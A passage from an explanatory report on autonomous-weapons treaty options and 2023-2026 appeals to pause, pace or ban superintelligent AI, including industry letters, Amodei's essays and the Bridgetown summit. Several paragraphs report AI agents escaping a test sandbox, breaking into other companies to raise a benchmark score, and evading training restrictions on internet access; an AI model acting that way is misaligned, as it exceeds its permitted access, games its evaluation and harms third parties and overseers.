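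The second way is to get a mandate from the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban did in 2016. The third is for willing governments to negotiate outside the UN, as in the Ottawa process on landmines. Human Rights Watch, which helped found Stop Killer Robots, had already recommended an independent process after the 2021 failure. Either way, a small group could not block a treaty, but the countries that make most of the weapons would probably not sign it.

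Unlike with landmines, few governments have large stocks of autonomous weapons to destroy, so a treaty would have to work by discouraging new ones. Campaigners told Excélsior that the weapons are relatively cheap and could spread quickly. This makes rules more urgent, but also makes it harder to keep the weapons from armed groups and countries outside the treaty.

A treaty without the main producers could still affect stronger armies than the nuclear ban does. In September 2025, 42 governments called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the list published by Article 36, a British campaign group, includes France, Germany, Italy and 13 other NATO members. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to join the talks on the nuclear ban. But calling for talks is much easier than giving up a weapon, and France and Germany might refuse to sign if Russia stayed out, especially after the recent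 withdrawals from the landmine treaty.

Negotiating elsewhere makes most sense for supporters who want a standard that other governments can join later. It makes less sense for those who mainly want to restrain Russia and the United States soon, but they have no promising route in Geneva either. Waiting until 2028 would keep those countries in the talks, but it would also give armies two more years to become dependent on the weapons.

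### The US-Chinese understanding

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in China in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

If Bessent described it accurately, the two presidents accepted a very weak form of a principle that campaigners have promoted for years. A person who switches on an autonomous weapon is "involved" in the attack, even if the weapon then chooses the target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain human, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

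Critics can quote Bessent's remark, but either government can dispute what the presidents meant, and China can say it never published such a commitment. The understanding did not lead either country to support the treaty. Weeks earlier, the United States had voted against the First Committee's call for negotiations, and China had abstained.

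## Calls to slow or ban superintelligent AI, 2023 to 2026

A series of appeals that began in 2023 concerns how fast companies should develop the most capable AI, and whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. These appeals are separate from the autonomous weapons talks, which concern how armies use AI. Many signatories run or work for the companies they wanted to restrain. Unlike the retired generals of 1996, who no longer commanded any missiles, some of these signatories could have stopped a training run themselves.

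### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and Elon Musk. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* notes that critics doubted anyone could enforce a pause, and that some signatories later distanced themselves from how the letter framed the problem.

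When researchers interviewed some signatories, many said they had neither expected a pause nor called for one. They thought companies were releasing AI dangerously fast, and they hoped the letter would alert developers and others. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after the letter.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no specific measures, so executives could sign it without changing anything they did.

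The next appeals made larger demands. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning things it must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Under the statement, the prohibition would be lifted only when most scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. The statement later gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

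The coalition was unusually broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories Bengio, Russell, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty, also signed.

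People could read the demand in different ways, which probably helped. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety, while others took it as a ban. The statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree or the public consents, so the prohibition could last a few years or forever.

In a poll FLI published at the same time, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed, based on the second figure, that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, since the other 95% could include people who wanted only light regulation or had no opinion.

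### The appeal from inside the companies

By mid-2026 AI companies themselves were asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

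A week later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

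The signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone else was doing the same.

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and 267 people signed anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed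 in the first day, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on rough LinkedIn headcounts. He also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The letter was therefore partly an employee petition and partly a lobbying position that the employers had approved.

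The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. A colleague said he did not favour stopping and would fight to prevent a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development and should prepare for one.

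Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, complained that the letter was too soft because "emerging risks" could refer to that summer's break-ins or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let people with different fears sign the same request. The signatories agreed on a step but not on what it should lead to, whereas people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons mostly agreed on the goal and argued about the steps.

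The demands had changed a good deal in three years:

| Appeal | Demand | Time limit or condition | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI companies, then governments |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | None | Nobody in particular |
| Red lines, September 2025 | International agreement on what AI must never do | By the end of 2026 | Governments |
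| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit its development | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents | Nobody in particular |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop the tools for a later slowdown | None | US government |

### Leaders who would slow down if others did

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would prefer somewhat slower progress but that this would require coordination. Amodei shared the preference, but thought the obstacle was that rival countries were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. A few days later he published an essay on the risks of AI. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) valued the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

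Hassabis and Amodei said they would slow down if the other companies did. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, and it is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so it would break an agreement even if it were certain that its rivals would keep it.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose there are two companies, and each gains 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race and nothing if it slows down alone. If racing alone is worth 3, a company should slow down once it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds. At that point, slowing and racing have the same expected value:

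*4p = 3p + 2(1 − p), so p = 2/3*

In that game, a public statement can change behaviour because it may make each company more confident that the other will hold back, and inspectors can raise that confidence further. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is always better, so neither statements nor inspectors will help without penalties. Company leaders say they are in the first game. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and a company that expects to earn enormous sums from being first may be in the second.

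Anthropic had made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which required it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026, a month after Davos, and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change was consistent with what Amodei had said about rivals, but it also made the company harder to criticise, because critics could no longer hold it to a promise to stop even if others did not.

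### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly doing the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models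 from the weak ones of that time. But he argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for example, usually forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
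3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he did not want China to overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown, and that he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. That makes the third step harder, since China would have to accept limits while the United States tries to keep it behind.

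Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said companies could still keep new capabilities from the public, which would not slow the race inside the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

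Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If all companies slowed down together, the leader would keep its lead, and Amodei himself had presented it as a benefit that companies could take the extra time without losing a commercial advantage. Amodei's commercial interest in this plan is a good reason not to let him write the rules, though it does not show that he was insincere, and he also asked governments to require evaluators at other companies.

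In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might get there first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. By the definition used for nuclear weapons, a full halt is not an unreachable goal for Amodei, because he does not want one. He endorses a coordinated slowdown instead.

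### Training pauses after security incidents

Some companies paused work in 2026. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations during tests. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. The company stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards.

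Each pause followed a security failure, which the company gave as its reason for pausing. No company waited for a competitor to pause too, although the companies' leaders had said that slowing down alone was impractical. The pauses were short or limited to particular systems, so the companies gave up less than they would have in the general slowdown their leaders had in mind. The pauses also show that a company can survive a temporary stop.

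The US government had slowed some releases before the July letter appeared. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged it similarly capable. The government acted because it feared what these models could do, but Trump opposed slowing the industry as a whole.

The appeals of 2023 and 2025 led no leading company to pause, but the break-ins of 2026 led to several pauses within weeks. This suggests that the pauses would have happened without any open letter, though the comparison is imperfect because the models were also far more capable by 2026. The letters may have made it easier for a chief executive to admit to a pause without looking weak, but no company has said so.

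### Washington's response

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill goes further than the October 2025 statement, which would allow the ban to end. To become law, it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again.

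Trump had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any international scheme for governing AI. A week later, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

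The accord allowed Trump to support safety without accepting a limit on speed, and the companies could sign it without giving up anything that a competitor kept. It might turn out to be legitimation, or it might prepare the way for a law. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei treats it as progress, saying that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also proposes a law with five elements:

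- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- measures to pace the most advanced AI

The accord may weaken the case for such a law if Congress decides that the companies are already doing enough.

Like Trump, China at first reacted coldly to Amodei. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that he was trying to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto. Yet after Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on AI. The arrangement resembles the 1963 hotline, which Washington and Moscow could agree on because it limited no weapons. The two presidents' November understanding on military decisions did not restrict AI development either.

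The Hugging Face break-in probably helped the incident channel more than the letters did, because it gave both governments an example of what they might need to report. Neither government has accepted a limit on AI development.

### From New York to Bridgetown

Other governments were more willing to discuss control of AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Guterres called for "responsible pacing". By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Nordic declaration.

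Anthony Aguirre, who had become FLI's president, welcomed these calls but wanted governments to act immediately. He asked them to require licences before companies develop or release AI, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. These demands are much more specific than the prohibition proposed in 2025, and a legislator could vote for one without the others.

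On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* said beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants and planned no negotiated outcome. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were expected to attend. Military AI was not on the agenda.

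Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to finish it within a year, with credible independent oversight. He wanted shared ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The framework would help countries build their own safety institutions, without being a treaty or regulation. Many countries lack such institutions. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones.

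The summit's formal call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in poorer countries. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the meeting that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but needed to spread faster in those countries. Spreading AI is compatible with slowing its development, since a clinic in Barbados can use more AI while a laboratory in California trains new models more slowly. Still, most of the governments present considered being left out as urgent a worry as superintelligence.

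France's president, Emmanuel Macron, went somewhat further in a video message. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his own Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in participating markets. If enough large markets joined, that could pressure American companies without Trump's consent.

The 2025 appeal asked for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that date, the governments at Bridgetown were being asked to start discussing something weaker. Guterres's successor will inherit this deadline along with the one on autonomous weapons.

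### What the statements added

The July letter's most visible effect was on what people said. Five weeks after it appeared, state lawmakers called on companies to "pace the frontier". Amodei used the letter's title for his essay and linked to the letter, Altman repeated the phrase, and Guterres spoke of pacing at the UN. The earlier word "pause" had put off people who did not want to stop, including Amodei. Because the letter avoided that word, executives had something they could support in public.

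The 2025 call for a prohibition may have helped by making pacing sound moderate, which would be a radical flank effect. The timing fits, but none of the executives said the call had influenced them. Anthropic's June research on self-improving AI and the July break-in explain their change of tone at least as well.

The calls have had much less effect on law. The three state safety laws already existed when their sponsors began using the language of pacing. Sanders's bill and Amodei's five principles are proposals, and the accord is not binding. A federal law could still follow, and if it limited the speed of recursive self-improvement, both FLI and Anthropic could fairly claim some of the credit. In September, two months before Amodei proposed limits, FLI had demanded a complete halt to such work.

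The best evidence that a statement changed a company's conduct is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment on 12 September, and Altman matched it in his reply to Amodei's essay. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so it might have done something similar later, but he probably wouldn't have made that promise then if his main rival hadn't just done so. Amodei describes this as a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a safety practice to attract employees and customers.

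By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the companies were giving evaluators less access than employees had, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who cannot see how a company trains its models would struggle to tell its rivals whether it had slowed down, and without knowing that, the rivals have little reason to slow down themselves.

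## The dispute over endorsing an AI halt thought unreachable

Some AI safety researchers think a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI would be the best policy, but don't expect governments to agree to one. They can campaign for a halt anyway, mention it as their ideal while recommending something else, or talk only about policies that are more likely to be adopted. Several of them argued publicly about which to do in October 2023, and employees of AI companies were still debating it in 2025.

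People who think a halt would do harm even if every country joined don't face this choice. They can refuse to endorse a halt simply because they don't want one. Some fear that an authority strong enough to enforce a halt everywhere could become a permanent tyranny.

### Naming an ideal and recommending something else

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called a halt their ideal but recommended responsible scaling policies instead. Under such a policy, which Anthropic had just adopted, a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would make it pause until its safeguards caught up.

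Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that a "durable, global, effectively enforced, and hardware-inclusive pause" would reduce risk further than even very good scaling policies. He expected it to be politically difficult and costly, so he did not want it to be the only option. He thought good scaling policies, backed by regulation and international coordination, could cut the risk about tenfold, because clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe and make a pause easier to get. A reader called the tenfold figure "wild" and guessed that even a strong treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Neither estimate is based on measurement, but someone who expects as little from a treaty as this reader did has less reason to risk anything by asking for one.

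Karnofsky went further in *We're Not Ready* (2023), writing that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. His pause would cover general improvements in AI, new algorithms that contribute to them, and the production of chips for large training runs. It would end when researchers knew how to advance AI somewhat with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before they went beyond that point. He thought the world might need to alternate between pauses and small advances for decades.

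Neither man was campaigning for this. Karnofsky was undecided about whether he should, but he thought somebody ought to try, partly to learn how far the public could be mobilised. He published his ideal so that readers would not mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition, or think he considered scaling policies sufficient. He preferred to promote those policies because people who thought the risks small or distant could also accept that a company should pause under certain conditions.

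He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader wondered how much this explained his preference for scaling policies. These ties are a good reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't affect whether the argument about building a wider coalition is sound.

The compromise did not last as long as its supporters had hoped. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, less than two and a half years after adopting it. Christiano and Karnofsky had both warned that voluntary policies would not be enough without regulation, so they could fairly say that governments had failed to provide it. But the reversal shows that a reachable policy can also fail, which advocates of a halt can point out when people call them unrealistic.

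### The case for saying it

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe attacked people who thought an AI halt would be best but infeasible and kept quiet about it. Leahy and Gabe said they had met many such people, who feared that endorsing a halt would make others take them less seriously on feasible policies. These people avoided outright falsehoods but chose their words tactically, which Leahy and Gabe called lying because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs.

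Leahy and Gabe also had a practical complaint. When people praised scaling policies in public but privately wanted AI progress to stop, others told Leahy and Gabe that their view was a minority one even among safety researchers. If they are right, the belief that a halt is unreachable makes it harder to reach. Each expert stays silent because a halt has little support, and that silence makes the support look smaller than it is.

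Leahy and Gabe accused Christiano of "the loudest silence", but he published his ideal at about the same time. One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. The reader is right about honesty, but everyone can see that $15 is less than $20. By contrast, a legislator who hears a safety researcher praise a scaling policy may not realise that the researcher would rather stop, and may conclude that scaling is safe.

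Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that many of these people stayed silent because they did not believe AI progress should stop. Leahy and Gabe reported conversations but gave no numbers, so it is hard to know how many experts were hiding their support for a halt and how many did not support one.

In the replies to Christiano's post, one reader made a milder proposal that every scaling policy and detailed proposal for regulation should say a good global pause would be better, if its authors thought so. The reader wanted everyone with real influence over policy, though not necessarily the general public, to know that experts considered a pause ideal and doubted only whether governments could achieve it in the right form. Officials who don't know this have little reason to look for a way to achieve it.

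The milder proposal requires much less courage than a campaign and would still give officials information they lack. In May 2023, for example, a US senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman talked about jobs. After another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, he said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A senator could easily have left that hearing without learning that some experts feared extinction, let alone that some wanted a halt.

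A third argument is based on what company heads have already said. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* notes that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time. It argues that these positions are close to the statement's October 2025 call for a prohibition, and that signing would make it harder for them to say that coordination will never happen.

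One reader replied that an executive who called for a prohibition while still building the technology would look like a hypocrite. The reader wanted the statement to say clearly that any commitment would apply only if the world managed to coordinate. That condition would suit the assurance game company leaders say they are in.

The argument is a deliberate attempt at rhetorical entrapment, which means pressing people to act in line with what they have said publicly. It works only to the extent that the executives' statements match the demand. Hassabis had said he would prefer somewhat slower progress, which falls far short of supporting a prohibition. Amodei has called stopping undesirable as well as infeasible, so his professed values give him a reason not to sign.

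### The case against saying it

People who oppose endorsing a halt often say that it is not politically feasible, and that experts would do more good by using their time and influence on something likelier. A halt would need at least the United States and China, and Trump has rejected even a slowdown. Supporters reply that experts who endorse a halt also tell officials how serious the danger is, and that officials who understand this may take other precautions even if they never agree to a halt. This is a good reason for experts to say that a halt would be ideal, but a much weaker reason to spend years campaigning for one.

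A more serious worry is that a campaign for a full halt could produce a bad partial one. Karnofsky described several ways this could happen. Researchers might move from countries that paused to countries that didn't. A government might ban large training runs but allow better chips and algorithms, so progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. A weakly enforced halt might stop cautious developers and leave only reckless ones working.

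Leaving out hardware can have a large effect. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, then after a ten-year ban that covered only training, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money. Christiano therefore called the effects of a Western pause without limits on new chips "more ambiguous". A unilateral American pause would also let China catch up, leaving both countries less room to slow down later, when it might matter more. China could gain less ground if its companies depend heavily on copying American models, because their progress would then slow as well.

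Karnofsky thought an American law against training larger models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without an international agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it did nothing about chips or algorithms and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

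Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a full halt from 1% to 2%, and a full halt is worth 100 units. The campaign also raises the chance of a harmful partial pause from 10% to 15%, and such a pause costs 30 units:

*0.01 × 100 − 0.05 × 30 = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5*

The campaign does net harm, but it would do good if the loss from a partial pause were less than 20 units. Mentioning the ideal in a policy paper would probably change both chances much less, so its risks and benefits would both be smaller.

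The last objection is that endorsing a halt damages credibility. One reader, replying to Christiano, compared it to requiring every climate scientist to say that ending capitalism would solve climate change, and argued that saying so would not help even if it were true. Others answered that saying a policy would work is different from endorsing it, and that an expert can name both an ideal and a practical recommendation in the same statement. The first reader's side doubted that the general public would follow the distinction.

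Employees of AI companies risk more by endorsing a halt. A researcher who says on a podcast that the whole industry should stop may not get permission for another interview, and may lose influence over safety decisions inside the company. But if companies only allow interviews with employees who keep quiet about supporting a halt, the public will get a misleading picture of what researchers think.

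Some evidence from nuclear politics suggests that endorsing a goal thought unreachable harms a person's career but need not end it. Chuck Hagel's signature on the Global Zero report hurt him at his confirmation hearing, but he still became Secretary of Defense. An AI expert who endorses a halt and wants a government job might face similar questions. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have much less to fear, because they already have great reputations and don't depend on an AI company.

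### Whether large demands help moderate ones

Supporters of a halt can also argue that demanding one makes smaller measures look reasonable, even if the halt never happens. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this idea with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

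Participants read about a comparison group and then about a moderate group in the same movement. The researchers varied the comparison group's aims and tactics separately but kept the description of the moderate group the same. In the animal rights experiment, the comparison group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw animal blood over meat trucks, with some advocating violence.

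Average support for the moderate animal rights group was as follows, with a standard deviation of about 1.7:

| Comparison group's aims | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Radical tactics by the comparison group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 overall, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect in the climate experiment was about the same relative size. The moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, and people identified with it more. Radical aims had no clear effect on support (*p* = 0.72), although they made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group.

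Most people who call for an AI halt pursue this radical aim peacefully, by signing statements or demonstrating. The closest comparison is therefore in the column for peaceful tactics, where the figure rises from 4.90 to 5.12 with radical aims. If the experimental groups were equal in size, that difference is only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Support for the comparison group itself fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its aims were radical. Experts who call for a halt while also advising governments on smaller measures would probably lose support too, and any benefit would go to other people who had asked only for the smaller measures.

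Simpson and colleagues note that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about both groups within a short time. If people heard about the radical group first and the moderate group much later, they might remember the movement as extreme and judge the moderates by that. The participants also did not hear from opponents, who in a real debate would try to link the two groups.

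Psychologists have also studied what happens when the same person makes a large request and then a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked people on a university campus to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day, unpaid. According to *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, 83% refused. The researchers first asked other people to volunteer for two hours a week for at least two years. After these people refused, the researchers asked them about the zoo trip, and half agreed.

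FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one direct replication, which Oliver Genschow and colleagues published in 2021 and which found similar rates of agreement. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from a society of social psychologists, says the results support the original explanation that people feel they should return a concession. It also cautions that this is one replication of one finding.

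That explanation makes the effect less useful to supporters of a halt. In another of the 1975 experiments, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. An organisation that demands a halt can't expect this effect to help a separate organisation that asks for safety audits. To use the effect, the same organisation would have to give up its demand for a halt, or at least appear to, which people who sincerely want one would be reluctant to do. Harvard's Program on Negotiation also warns that the technique may work less well if people notice it.

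Neither kind of experiment shows what a government would do in treaty negotiations. The students on campus had to decide immediately whether to give up one day, and most would never see the researcher again. Governments negotiate for years, employ people to work out what the other side will settle for, and may lose a war if they concede too much. Simpson and colleagues measured public support, which can influence a government but doesn't decide how senators vote or whether China accepts inspectors.

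The nuclear cases give little support to the idea that a huge demand makes rivals accept a smaller one. Khrushchev's offer to disband all armies did not make the Americans more willing to limit testing. Agreement came after negotiators had separated the test ban from general disarmament.

### How far nuclear experience applies to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that private industry leads AI development, that software is hard to monitor, and that AI changes very quickly. They also note that there is no agreement on AI's danger comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

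Private ownership makes an AI halt easier than nuclear disarmament in one way. A government that eliminates its nuclear weapons gives up its own means of defence, whereas one that stops a company from training a larger model is regulating somebody else, as governments routinely do with drugs and aircraft. But AI companies can lobby, move some of their work abroad and argue that stopping them would help China. If the armed forces come to rely on the companies' models, regulating the companies will become more like disarmament.

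Commercial value is probably a greater obstacle. A country saves money when it stops building warheads, but an AI company that stops improving its models may lose customers and investors. In the replies to Karnofsky, one reader argued that a pause of more than ten years that included hardware would effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia and seriously damage the manufacturer TSMC. Another thought the cost would depend on the rules, since requiring chips with built-in monitoring might protect the leading firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention let the chemical industry keep selling its ordinary products under inspection. An AI halt could also leave existing models on sale, but it would take away the future products that investors are paying for.

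Verification is another difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty told the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Both sides could check this physical measurement. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously.

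A halt would be easier to verify, because inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone was training a more capable model. Several of the researchers in Hatz's review would start with advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. A data centre that serves customers during the day could also train a new model at night, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. And people can copy a finished model, unlike a bomb, and carry the copy across a border.

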